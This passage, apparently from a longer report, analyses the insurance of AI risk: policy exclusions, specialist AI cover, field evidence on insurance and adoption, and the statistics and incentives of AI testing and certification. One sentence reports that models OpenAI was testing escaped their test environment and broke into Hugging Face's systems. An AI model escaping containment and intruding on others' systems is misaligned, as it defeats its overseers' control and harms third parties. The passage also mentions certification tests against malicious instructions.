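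In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such clauses with a list of 55 AI threats. They judged that Berkley's broadest wording excludes 39 of them and the ISO forms only three, but warn that a court could read "arising out of" much more broadly.

The ISO forms might not affect the hospital's $20 million loss, because a missed diagnosis normally falls under malpractice insurance and many diagnostic tools are not generative. The hospital would have to read its malpractice policy to find out whether it has silent cover, an exclusion or a clear promise to pay.

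A precise exclusion at least reduces ambiguity about who pays, because the customer knows it must bear the loss itself or buy other insurance. A vague exclusion leaves insurers and customers arguing over what counts as AI, instead of over whether a policy that doesn't mention AI covers its failures. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has a business reason to oppose broad exclusions, but the two wordings above support his warning.

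More exclusions may follow, as Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was considering some for AI agents. That month, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CSIS, security chiefs were afterwards advised to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the policy may not pay for what an agent does.

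### What insurers sell

Affirmative cover is insurance that expressly covers specified AI losses. It is new and comes mostly from specialist firms. Several of these firms design and sell the policies, while larger insurers provide the money.

| Seller | Start of AI cover | What the policy responds to | Highest limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | A model performs worse than an agreed threshold | – |
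| Armilla | April 2025 | Liability for a model's errors, invented content or poor performance, and breaches of regulations | $25m |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | Liability for failures of AI agents | $50m |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | – |
| CFC | June 2026 | AI losses named in seven of its existing types of policy | – |

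(The details come from CSIS and from Leung and colleagues. A dash means that neither gives a limit. The dates for AIUC and CFC are when AIUC announced itself publicly and when CFC added AI to those policies.)

Munich Re's aiSure avoids some of the difficulty of pricing. Suppose a vendor promises that its tool will misread no more than 2% of documents. Munich Re examines the tool and agrees to pay if the measured rate exceeds that figure. Nobody has to sue or prove negligence, and Munich Re can estimate the rate from thousands of test documents. This works for frequent errors that someone counts, but less well for the hospital's rare $20 million failure, because a year's records would usually contain no such failures.

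Armilla, AIUC and Testudo offer liability cover, which pays when an AI failure leads to a claim against the customer. Their policies can pay out for a rare disaster, but the insurer has much less evidence for estimating how likely one is. AIUC requires customers to pass an audit against its own safety standard, AIUC-1.

Armilla's and AIUC's limits are both above $20 million, so either would be large enough for the hospital's loss. The more likely obstacles are the price, the policy's conditions and the insurer's view of the tool. But if a bank could lose $500 million from a faulty lending model, even AIUC's limit would cover only a tenth of that loss.

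Some customers need cover for a model they did not build and cannot inspect. The insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own models, so a clinic that uses a commercial chatbot would not benefit. HSB, an insurer that is part of Munich Re, has sold AI liability cover to small businesses since March 2026.

Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 26 policies and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. Insurers took a visible position on 461 of them. They offered cover in 53% of those, were silent in 28% and excluded the threat in 20%. These percentages count a small product that few firms buy the same as a cyber policy that thousands hold, so they do not mean that insurance covers half of all AI risk. The researchers also relied largely on marketing material and call the share with cover an upper bound.

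Insurers specialise in different AI risks. Several cover invented content or copyright claims, Munich Re concentrates on models whose performance gets worse over time, and Coalition helps customers respond to deepfakes. None of these products covers the combined losses when one widely used model fails across many companies.

### Cover for the AI laboratories

The developers of the largest models know their systems well but face claims too large for the insurance market to cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and CSIS reports that the company is paying it from its own funds.

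Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity (money they are willing to put at risk) for these companies. Kalinich thinks insurers could bear a very large loss at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused at once by a provider's mistake. This is like the earlier example of the 1,000 policies, with the developer as the shared cause.

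Ambiguity explains only part of the gap in coverage. Liability insurance has never paid for deliberate wrongdoing, so a developer that knowingly copies pirated books might not be covered for the resulting claim, even if insurers could estimate its cost exactly.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure its own risks. A captive sets money aside for claims and can buy reinsurance for part of them. But the developer's shareholders still bear any loss the captive keeps, so a captive does not increase the amount of risk that outside insurers will bear. Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe customers, such as hospitals and banks, which leaves those customers with more of the loss.

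### Will a market form as it did for cyber risk?

CSIS warns that insurers' withdrawal could sharply slow AI adoption. Many companies refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, so CSIS argues that many businesses effectively cannot do anything that nobody will insure. Its proposed remedies include a national database of AI incidents, a government backstop for catastrophic losses and licensed organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the CSIS paper.

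Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, American scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies are already paying some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as one did for cyber risk.

The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow cover and very low limits. Over the next two decades, ISO introduced clauses that removed data losses from general liability policies, and specialists began to sell the missing cover. Between 2013 and 2017, major data breaches at companies including Target, Sony Pictures and Equifax gave insurers the loss records they had lacked. In 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses, and it phased in the rule from 2020. By then American customers were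 paying several billion dollars a year for separate cyber policies. (Whether insurers also made their customers more secure is a separate dispute.)

On this precedent, the exclusions of 2026 could be an early stage in creating a market. Customers with silent cover have little reason to buy an AI policy, but once insurers remove AI from their general policies, they can sell AI cover separately. The products from Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and CFC all appeared within about 14 months, without help from the American government.

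CSIS objects to the comparison with cyber insurance on two grounds. First, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and firms are deciding how to use AI now. Second, a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a defect in one AI model could hurt thousands of users. The second objection overstates the difference. CSIS itself cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty software update disrupted many companies at once, and Leung and colleagues trace insurers' worries about silent cyber cover to NotPetya, a malicious program that spread between companies in 2017. Cyber insurance kept growing despite such shared failures.

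The evidence for a retreat is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. CSIS says that the policies most businesses hold are still generally understood to cover AI, so the damage it fears would mostly come at future renewals. It also uses a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of policy to show insurers pulling back. About 80% of the combinations in the table have no cover, but the table derives from work that Aon published in 2023, before ISO wrote its exclusions. Most of the gaps are also ordinary, since employment policies, for example, aren't expected to cover patent disputes.

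Some figures that make AI look dangerous or easy to insure come from companies that sell the insurance. CSIS uses Testudo's count of American lawsuits over generative AI, which rose 978% between 2021, when few people used the technology, and 2025. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues predict that large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. The lawsuits and policies are real, but Testudo and AIUC both gain if customers worry about being uninsured.

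Abraham and Sharkey's prediction seems right for losses that affect one company at a time, such as those from a chatbot's false promise or a biased hiring tool. Several insurers already offer to cover these losses, and the claims they pay will help them price future policies. CSIS's argument is more convincing for failures of a model that thousands of companies share. Even Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier, at least for now. A hospital's AI policy could therefore cover losses when its own staff set the tool up badly, but not when the model itself is at fault.

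## Does insurance lead firms to adopt?

With full cover at $0.52 million a year, the hospital would adopt the tool. It would keep $0.48 million of the tool's $1 million whether the yearly chance of failure was 0.5% or 8%, so it would no longer need to know the odds.

An insurer will offer that price only if it sees the risk differently from the hospital or can bear it more easily. It may have more data. With records of 100 failures in 5,000 hospital-years of use, it can be fairly sure that the yearly chance of failure is between 1.6% and 2.4%, even though the hospital still considers 8% credible. Or it may know no more than the hospital but mind the ambiguity less, and so base its price on the best estimate. But insurers often dislike ambiguity too, which *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance* attributes to capital rules and to customers knowing things that insurers don't. If the insurer priced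 for the worst case, the premium would be $2.08 million and the hospital would refuse.

An insurer can also spread a loss that would cripple a single hospital. Suppose a hospital knows that the chance of failure is exactly 2%, but paying out $20 million would force it to close a profitable wing and lose another $35 million. The hospital expects to lose $0.1 million a year from the tool without insurance, but gains $0.48 million a year with it. Insurance therefore leads the hospital to adopt the tool even though it faces no ambiguity, so a rise in adoption after insurers start selling cover would not prove that ambiguity had been the obstacle.

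### Partial and disputed cover

Most real policies have limits, and insurers sometimes refuse to pay. The table compares the hospital's options, in millions of dollars a year.

| Policy | Premium | Expected result at a 2% chance of failure | Expected result at an 8% chance | Decision under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.60 | −0.60 | Stay out |
| Full cover | 0.52 | +0.48 | +0.48 | Adopt |
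| Cover up to $10 million | 0.26 | +0.54 | −0.06 | Stay out |
| Full cover, but the insurer might refuse half the time | 0.52 | +0.28 | −0.32 | Stay out |

At the same premium rate, the hospital needs a little over $11 million of cover before it will adopt. With full cover, it adopts only if it is confident that the insurer would refuse fewer than 30% of claims. A hospital that relies on silent cover, or on a policy with a vague exclusion, may not have that confidence.

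Partial cover still has some value. The $10 million policy raises the chance of failure at which the hospital breaks even from 5% to 7.4%. If tests then lowered the hospital's upper bound on the chance of failure from 8% to 7%, it would adopt, though neither the policy nor the tests would be enough alone.

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, proved that people who dislike ambiguity want more insurance. But *Do You Trust Your Insurer?* shows that they want less when the ambiguity is about whether the insurer will pay a valid claim. A customer whose claim is refused loses the premium on top of the original loss, and so ends up worse off than with no insurance. Dercon, Gunning and Zeitlin (2015), in *The demand for insurance under limited trust*, studied the same problem among insurance buyers in Kenya.

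Biener, Landmann and Santana, in *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*, ran a large experiment in the Philippines to measure how doubt about whether an insurer will pay affects demand for insurance. Participants started with 210 units of money, had a 30% chance of losing 150 of them, and could insure the whole loss for 50. When they knew the insurer had a 10% chance of not paying, demand fell by 17.1 percentage points, although that chance cost a buyer only 4.5 units on average. When they did not know the chance, demand fell by another 14.5 points.

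The second drop hardly faded as participants gained experience, partly because they ignored what happened to other people's claims. Biener and colleagues could not tell whether participants disliked the ambiguity or simply expected the worst, since both would produce the same choices. Either way, an insurer would sell more policies if customers could see how often it pays. (Biener and colleagues note that American state regulators received more than 30,000 complaints in 2014 about refusals, delays and poor settlements, roughly half of all complaints about insurance.)

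### Farmers, seeds and rainfall

Researchers can offer insurance to some farmers and not to others, at random, and then see what they plant. Giné and Yang (2009), in *Insurance, credit, and technology adoption*, did this with 787 farmers in central Malawi. All could borrow to buy improved groundnut seed, with or without a package of hybrid maize seed and fertiliser. Farmers in 16 localities could take an ordinary loan, while borrowers in 16 others also had to buy rainfall insurance, which would pay off some or all of the loan if the rains failed. The insurance was priced close to its expected payout, plus a government tax.

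Of the farmers offered an ordinary loan, 33.0% took it, compared with 17.6% of those offered an insured loan. Insurance should have made the loan more attractive, because rainfall was by far the largest risk to the harvest. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Giné and Yang estimated the drop at about 13 percentage points. They called the evidence for it "at best suggestive" because each offer went to whole localities rather than individual farmers. They were more confident that insurance did not raise take-up by five points or more.

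Giné and Yang's explanation is that the farmers already had a kind of insurance, because lenders in Malawi rarely seized a defaulter's possessions. A farmer whose crop failed lost little besides the crop. The premium was therefore just an extra charge, which raised the interest on a groundnut loan from 27.5% to between about 38% and 44%. The loan data support this explanation. Richer and better-educated farmers, who probably had more to lose by defaulting, were more likely to take the insured loan, while wealth and education made no difference to who took the uninsured one.

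The owners of a company have similar protection. Suppose a small clinic is worth $3 million, would gain $0.5 million a year from the diagnostic tool, and would go bankrupt after a $20 million failure. Its owners can lose only the $3 million, so at an 8% chance of failure they expect to gain $0.26 million a year without insurance. If they have to buy the $0.52 million policy, they expect to lose $0.02 million a year, so they reject the tool. Compulsory insurance would therefore stop this clinic from adopting the tool, but without insurance, injured patients could recover only a small part of what they were owed.

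Bryan (2019), in *Ambiguity aversion decreases the impact of partial insurance*, offers a different explanation and tests it on data from trials in Malawi and Kenya. Rainfall insurance is partial because it pays when the rain fails, whether or not the crop does. A farmer who has grown the same maize for 20 years knows how often the two happen together, but a farmer planting new seed doesn't.

Suppose drought comes one year in five, and the farmer thinks the new crop will also fail one year in five. If the crop fails only in droughts, the policy pays out exactly when the farmer needs the money. If it fails only in wet years, because of a disease that thrives in the damp, the farmer loses the crop and the premium and receives no payout. A farmer who plans for the worst therefore sees the policy as a cost that brings no protection. Bryan argues that this problem is greatest for new technologies,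 and that the farmers' lost income may be substantial.

Bryan compares farmers who dislike ambiguity with farmers who do not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Biener and colleagues make this criticism, but they still think the study clearly suggests that such doubts matter outside the laboratory. Giné and Yang also mention two simpler possibilities, that some farmers took the offer of insurance as a warning that the seed was risky, and that some thought the nearest weather station was too far away to measure the rain on their own fields.

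Bryan's argument applies closely to AI insurance policies that name particular failures. A hospital might buy cover for losses from content that a model invents, then suffer a loss because the supplier changed the model overnight. The less the hospital knows about how the tool fails, the harder it is to tell whether a policy covers the right failures. An insurer could avoid this problem by covering any loss the tool causes, but it would then have to price all of those losses.

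After the trial, one of the lenders in Malawi decided to offer only insured loans. According to J-PAL's *Insurance, Credit and Technology Adoption in Malawi*, borrowers generally do not know about the insurance, so it protects the lender but cannot encourage them to plant riskier crops. Silent cover for AI has the same weakness, because a hospital that does not realise its policy would pay has no reason to take more risk with AI.

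### When insurance did increase investment

Results from Ghana suggest the opposite. In *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 502 maize-farming households to four groups. One group received free rainfall insurance worth about $47 an acre, one received cash averaging $420 per farmer, one received both, and one received neither.

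Insured farmers spent considerably more on their farms and cultivated more land, while cash alone had relatively little effect. The farmers evidently could find the money but had been unwilling to risk it. They chose how much land to plant before the insurance could pay out, so at least that part of the increase came from the promise of protection, not the payments.

It is less clear that the extra investment paid off. Harvests were somewhat larger in the insured group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and no group's harvest rose in value by more than the farmers' spending. One season is a short test, but insurance can evidently increase investment without making it profitable.

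The insurance in Ghana was free, whereas farmers in Malawi had to pay for theirs. Karlan and colleagues later sold policies at randomly chosen prices. In the third year, 64% of farmers bought at a subsidised $4.00 an acre, 56% at $7.90, which equalled the expected payout, and 40% at the market price of $11.90. Many farmers therefore wanted insurance even when it cost more than the expected payout. But free insurance also reached many who would not have paid for it, so the first-year results may not carry over to a market where customers pay the full price.

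The Ghanaian farmers were also investing more in a crop they knew well, and the insurance covered a danger they had faced all their lives. Their response shows that people take bigger risks when they are insured against a familiar loss. It is weaker evidence that insurance helps people try something whose failures they do not understand. A bank that already uses an AI tool to sort documents and has counted the tool's errors resembles the farmers in Ghana, while a hospital considering its first diagnostic tool is more like the farmers in Malawi.

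Insurance does not always change behaviour, even when it costs nothing extra. Karlan, Kutsoati and McMillan offered some farmers loans that protected them against a fall in crop prices, and offered others ordinary loans at the same interest rate. The protection had little effect on how many farmers borrowed. Most farmers wanted a loan anyway, which left little room for an increase.

In Ghana, demand for insurance rose after farmers or people they knew received a payout, and fell among farmers who had bought insurance but received nothing because the rain was good. This could be a serious problem for AI insurance if payouts are rare. A hospital with a 2% annual chance of failure would wait 50 years, on average, to make a claim. But among 100 insured hospitals with the same risk, about two would claim each year, so an insurer that published its payments could give each hospital evidence it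 would not get from its own claims.

### What happened when terrorism cover disappeared

CSIS claims that a lack of insurance halts business. Its most striking example is the 2012 sanctions, which cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major ports require this insurance, so the tankers could not unload and Iran's exports collapsed. But the sanctions also restricted who could buy and pay for the oil, so the loss of insurance was not the only cause.

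CSIS also cites the withdrawal of war-risk insurance for ships in the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. The ships faced missiles and mines at the time, and many would surely have stayed away even with insurance.

The United States after 11 September 2001 is a better test, because terrorism insurance disappeared across a large economy in which most activity was still possible. The attacks cost insurers more than $45 billion, adjusted for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, reports that insurers had excluded terrorism from their policies in 45 states by early 2002. Lenders often require buildings to be insured, so many people feared that construction would stall.

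In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the government would share the largest losses. When he signed it, President George W. Bush said that billions of dollars' worth of building projects had been cancelled or postponed for lack of cover. Trout and colleagues go further, stating that the collapse of terrorism insurance "froze construction and grounded aviation".

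If lack of cover had frozen construction, the end of the shortage should have greatly benefited builders and their lenders. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004) looked for this benefit in share prices. They measured how shares in each of six industries moved relative to the market at 13 events, from the first proposals in October 2001 to the signing of the Act.

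Shares in banks, insurers, property trusts and transport companies fell relative to the market in most of the periods that Brown and colleagues examined around when the Senate passed the Act and when Bush signed it. Construction shares did not change significantly. Utility shares rose before the Senate vote but fell when Bush signed.

Brown and colleagues suggest several reasons. Investors may have thought that the Act would hold back better private insurance, or that it would replace more generous government help after a future attack. The Act also left out nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, perhaps the most serious threats. Insurers also had a reason to dislike it, because they could no longer refuse to cover terrorism.

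These results weaken the claim that construction froze, but they do not show that the shortage was harmless. Share prices measure what investors expected compared with the alternatives, and some may have expected a more generous law. A large construction company could also do well overall while a few skyscraper projects waited for finance. (Brown and colleagues themselves warn that a policy can lower share prices and still benefit the economy.)

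More telling, many businesses still seemed to go without terrorism insurance after the Act required insurers to offer it, so they were evidently able to operate without it. In aviation, a shortage of insurance was only one of the industry's troubles after the attacks, since the government had closed American airspace and many passengers were afraid to fly.

A report by the consultancy Analysis Group was more favourable, concluding that the Act had improved the market for terrorism cover and steadied the economy. PropertyCasualty360's *Study Details TRIA's Economic Impacts* (2006) notes that industry trade groups commissioned the report while Congress was deciding whether to extend the Act. Those groups had an interest in the result.

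Lack of insurance seems to stop an activity mainly when a third party, such as a port or a mortgage lender, demands proof of cover. AI exclusions could therefore seriously hinder AI adoption if hospitals' lenders, or the companies that buy from AI vendors, start requiring AI cover. If nobody requires it, a firm can decide whether to bear any losses itself, based on its own view of the risk.

### A simulated market for AI insurance

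*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of AI insurance directly, but on simulated firms. The simulation included 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer. Over 300 simulated days, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, decided for each firm whether to use AI and whether to insure it. To generate realistic failures, the researchers had an AI agent carry out about 68,000 office tasks, such as drafting emails and tidying files, and converted its mistakes into financial losses.

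On the last day, 84% of firms used AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not. The gap averaged 26 to 30 percentage points over the whole period, so insurance sped up adoption more than it raised the final level. An average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without.

Yuan and colleagues ran the comparison only three times. The final gaps were 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 points, all in favour of insurance, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.1 to 18.7 points. More runs would give a more precise estimate, but only of how the simulated firms behave.

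The design also favours insurance. Each firm has a "panic" score that rises sharply after an uninsured loss and falls when an insurer pays, and the language model bases its decisions partly on the firm's condition. The researchers therefore built part of the effect they measured into the simulation. The language model may also have learned from economics texts that insurance encourages risk-taking, in which case its decisions would not be evidence of how real managers behave.

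Yuan and colleagues also held moral hazard and adverse selection constant, and their insurers paid according to fixed rules, so there could be no disputes over what counts as AI. Moral hazard, adverse selection and disputes are among the main reasons real insurance is expensive or unreliable. Without them, about 97% of the firms using AI ended up insured.

Even without insurance, three-quarters of the simulated firms adopted AI, but only 20% of EU firms used it in 2025. The simulation is most useful for showing how insurance might work. A payment soon after a bad loss can keep a firm solvent and prevent its neighbours from being scared off. Researchers could look for both effects in real markets.

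Firms that buy AI cover mostly use AI already or have decided to start, so their adoption rates would be high even if insurance had no effect. An insurer could get round this problem by copying the Ghana trial. It would offer the same AI policy to several hundred clinics or small lenders at randomly chosen prices, including some low enough that nearly everyone accepts, and record which of them were using the tool a year later. If the insurer also varied how clearly it promised to pay, it could find out whether firms stay away because of the price or because they doubt it would honour a claim.

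## Can testing and certification make failure rates known?

A fully insured hospital does not need to know how often its diagnostic tool fails. Without full insurance, the hospital in the running example needs evidence that the yearly chance of a serious failure is below 5%, the point at which the tool breaks even.

Suppose other hospitals have used the tool for a total of *n* system-years (one system running for one year) without a serious failure. If the true yearly chance is *p* and the years are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the record would be a one-in-20 stroke of luck:

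$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

(The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) Sixty system-years without a failure therefore lower the bound to 5%, whether 60 hospitals use the tool for one year or 20 use it for three.

A good tool can easily fail this test. If its true chance of failure is 2%, the probability of getting through 60 system-years without a failure is only about 30%, and a single failure raises the bound to nearly 8%. With 240 system-years, the hospitals could see up to six failures and still put the bound just below 5%, so a tool with a 2% chance of failure would pass about 80% of the time.

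Testing the tool in real use also means bearing its failures. If the tool is bad, with an 8% chance of failure per system each year, 60 system-years of use would produce about five failures and cost almost $100 million. Hospitals can avoid most of these losses by running the tool in the background and comparing its answers with the doctors' without acting on them. This would count the tumours the tool misses, but not those doctors would miss because they had come to rely on it.

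### Why the evidence doesn't add up

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the tool stays the same. If the developer replaces the model every three months, each hospital contributes a quarter of a system-year per version. Collecting 60 system-years on one version would then take 240 hospitals, and the data would not be complete until the developer replaced that version.

Discarding the old record at every update would be too harsh. Suppose instead that each quarterly update halves the weight of all earlier data, and that 100 hospitals use the tool. They add 25 system-years a quarter, but the weighted total (25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ...) never exceeds 50, so the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below 6%. Getting it below 5% would require more than 120 hospitals to use the tool. The halving is arbitrary, and a small bug fix should reduce the weight of earlier data less than a new underlying model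 does.

A new use weakens the record in the same way, because 60 clean system-years with adult chest scans are poor evidence about children's.

Faults shared by all customers are harder to rule out. If a defect would strike every hospital in the same year, 60 hospitals using the tool for one year amount to one trial, and after one clean trial the 95% upper bound on the chance of that defect in a given year is 95%. Lowering that bound requires more years of use or evidence about the defect itself, not more customers.

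Tests can also differ from real work. AI News reports that ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, had to put them through more than 5,000 simulated attacks to obtain a certificate. An agent that passed 5,000 in a row would have an upper bound of 0.06% on its failure rate per attempt, which still allows 60 failures a day among 100,000 calls. That bound would apply to real calls only if they resembled the simulated ones, which testers choose to be difficult. The expected loss depends on how often callers attempt such attacks, which simulations cannot measure.

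### Standards for management and for performance

Most hospitals cannot run such tests themselves, so they may ask a vendor for a certificate instead. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization helped publish in 2023. This ISO is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office, which wrote the AI exclusions. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which an accredited body first reviews the documents and then examines how the controls work in practice. The certificate lasts three years.

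Trout and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to test reliability but sets no score they must reach. They compare such a standard to asking whether a car has brakes, and a performance standard to measuring how far the car takes to stop. ISO/IEC 42001 also does not mention invented content. A vendor whose tool is wrong 1% of the time and one whose tool is wrong 10% of the time could both hold the certificate, so the hospital cannot learn the failure rate from it. Good management may still reduce failures, and a vendor that keeps proper logs can at least work out its own rate.

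A management standard may do more to clarify who pays for harm. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to use the voluntary AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as one measure of whether a company took reasonable care. Some proposed laws would go further by giving legal protection to verified systems.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the insurance start-up AIUC launched in 2025, includes performance tests. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes how certification works. AIUC looks for gaps in a company's controls and helps to close them. It then tests the agent for invented content, data leaks, unsafe actions and vulnerability to malicious instructions, and the auditor reviews the evidence. Most companies finish in four to eight weeks. BSI, the British standards body, now also audits companies'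 controls for AIUC-1.

An agent must reach set scores to pass. AIUC repeats the technical tests and revises the standard every quarter, according to Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC. Quarterly tests suit a technology that changes every few months much better than a three-year certificate does, but if a vendor updates its model the day after a test, the new version could still be in use for almost three months before the next one.

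The result matters for insurance mainly as a condition of entry. ElevenLabs' certificate made its voice agents eligible for a policy.

A hospital should also check what the certificate covers. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify and with which tools and data. Vendors can meet some controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model version the audit covered and request the latest quarterly test results.

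### A certifier that makes mistakes

Even an honest certifier measures risk with some error. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this for AI agents that act inside a person's online accounts, for example to shop or book travel. A website could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could still turn away an uncertified one. The certifier sees only

$$z=K+\varepsilon$$

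where *K* is the agent's true risk and ε is a random error, and it passes the agent if *z* is low enough. Zhang and Xu show that a certifier that demands more confidence is in effect applying a stricter standard.

Suppose the standard is the hospital's break-even point of 5%, and measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A certifier that passes every tool measured at 5% or less will pass a tool with a true failure rate of exactly 5% half the time. To cut that to one time in 20, it must lower the pass mark to about 3.4%.

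| True yearly chance of failure | Probability of passing, 5% mark | Probability of passing, 3.4% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 4% | 84% | 26% |
| 6% | 16% | 0.4% |

Suppose 50 tools have a true failure rate of 4% and are worth having, while another 50 have a true failure rate of 6% and are not. Under the looser pass mark, 42 good tools and eight bad ones pass. Under the stricter one, almost no bad tools pass, but only 13 good ones do.

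Either mark could be the better choice. A hospital gains $0.2 million a year from a good tool and loses $0.2 million from a bad one. If one hospital adopts each certified tool, the expected gain is $6.8 million a year under the looser mark and about $2.6 million under the stricter one. But about 16% of tools certified under the looser mark are bad, compared with under 2% under the stricter one. A hospital that plans for the worst case might dismiss a 2% chance of a bad tool as not credible, but it probably wouldn't dismiss a 16% chance, so the looser mark might not persuade it to adopt anything. The stricter mark also looks better if failures hurt patients in ways the hospital doesn't pay for.

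Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake, while moving the pass mark reduces one and increases the other. If the certifier halves its measurement error, which takes roughly four times as much data, the looser mark passes 98% of the good tools and 2% of the bad ones.

Some mistakes will remain. Zhang and Xu propose monitoring, liability and the power to suspend a certificate to limit the harm from false passes, and appeals and retests to help developers whose good agents failed. Zhang and Xu also warn that an expensive or opaque standard can keep competitors out. In their basic model, the developer improves its agent only enough to pass, which also limits what a demanding standard can achieve.

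### Who pays the auditor

The errors discussed so far have been random. A certifier that benefits from a pass may make errors that all favor passing.

Vendors choose and pay their AIUC-1 auditors, who compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, helps companies prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings.

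AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. This argument is good to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself, but weaker for any firm that earns a fee on each policy while a larger insurer pays most of the claims. Buyers have also had some influence on the standard, since more than 100 security executives from large companies contributed to it, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

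The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator or an association of hospitals could pay for AI audits in the same way, but would need a source of money for the fund.

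Supporters of AI certification usually point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a successful precedent. American property insurers founded it in 1894, when electrical equipment was new and setting buildings on fire. UL wrote standards and tested products against them, and its mark became an informal requirement for insuring products and selling them in shops. Rune Kvist of AIUC draws a similar lesson from car safety, telling Fortune (2025), "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies."

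Trout and colleagues describe a standard that UL introduced in 1996 for devices that cut the power when wiring sparks. The national electrical code began to require these devices in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The devices cannot account for all of the decline, because the code applies mainly to new buildings and homes also became safer in other ways during that period.

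UL also charges the manufacturers whose products it tests, so payment by the tested company does not always make a certifier unreliable. But UL has an advantage over anyone who certifies AI, because the toaster it tests is the same as the one people use at home and will still be the same in five years. Trout and colleagues concede that AI standards would need to change much faster.

### Do certificates change purchases or premiums?

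No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to measure whether an AI certificate leads customers to buy or insurers to charge less. The evidence comes mostly from companies that sell certificates or insurance. According to *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025), Armilla considers ISO/IEC 42001 certification when it decides whether to insure a company, and offers certified companies "the potential to qualify for preferential terms", but it gives no figure for how much they might save. More than 200 organisations had obtained the certificate by 2025, a small number for a standard open to any organisation that uses AI.

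Careful companies may find it cheaper to qualify for certification, as Zhang and Xu's model predicts, so lower insurance premiums for certified companies would not show that certification makes AI safer. An insurer can still use the certificate to identify careful companies. But a hospital considering whether to require certification from its vendors needs to know whether the process would improve a careless vendor.

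If a certification standard is lax, careless companies may be the most eager to get certified. Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. The company that issued the seal did little checking, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking trustworthy.

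An insurer could find out more by paying the certification costs of randomly chosen applicants and comparing their later sales and claims with those of the other applicants.

### Europe's missing standards

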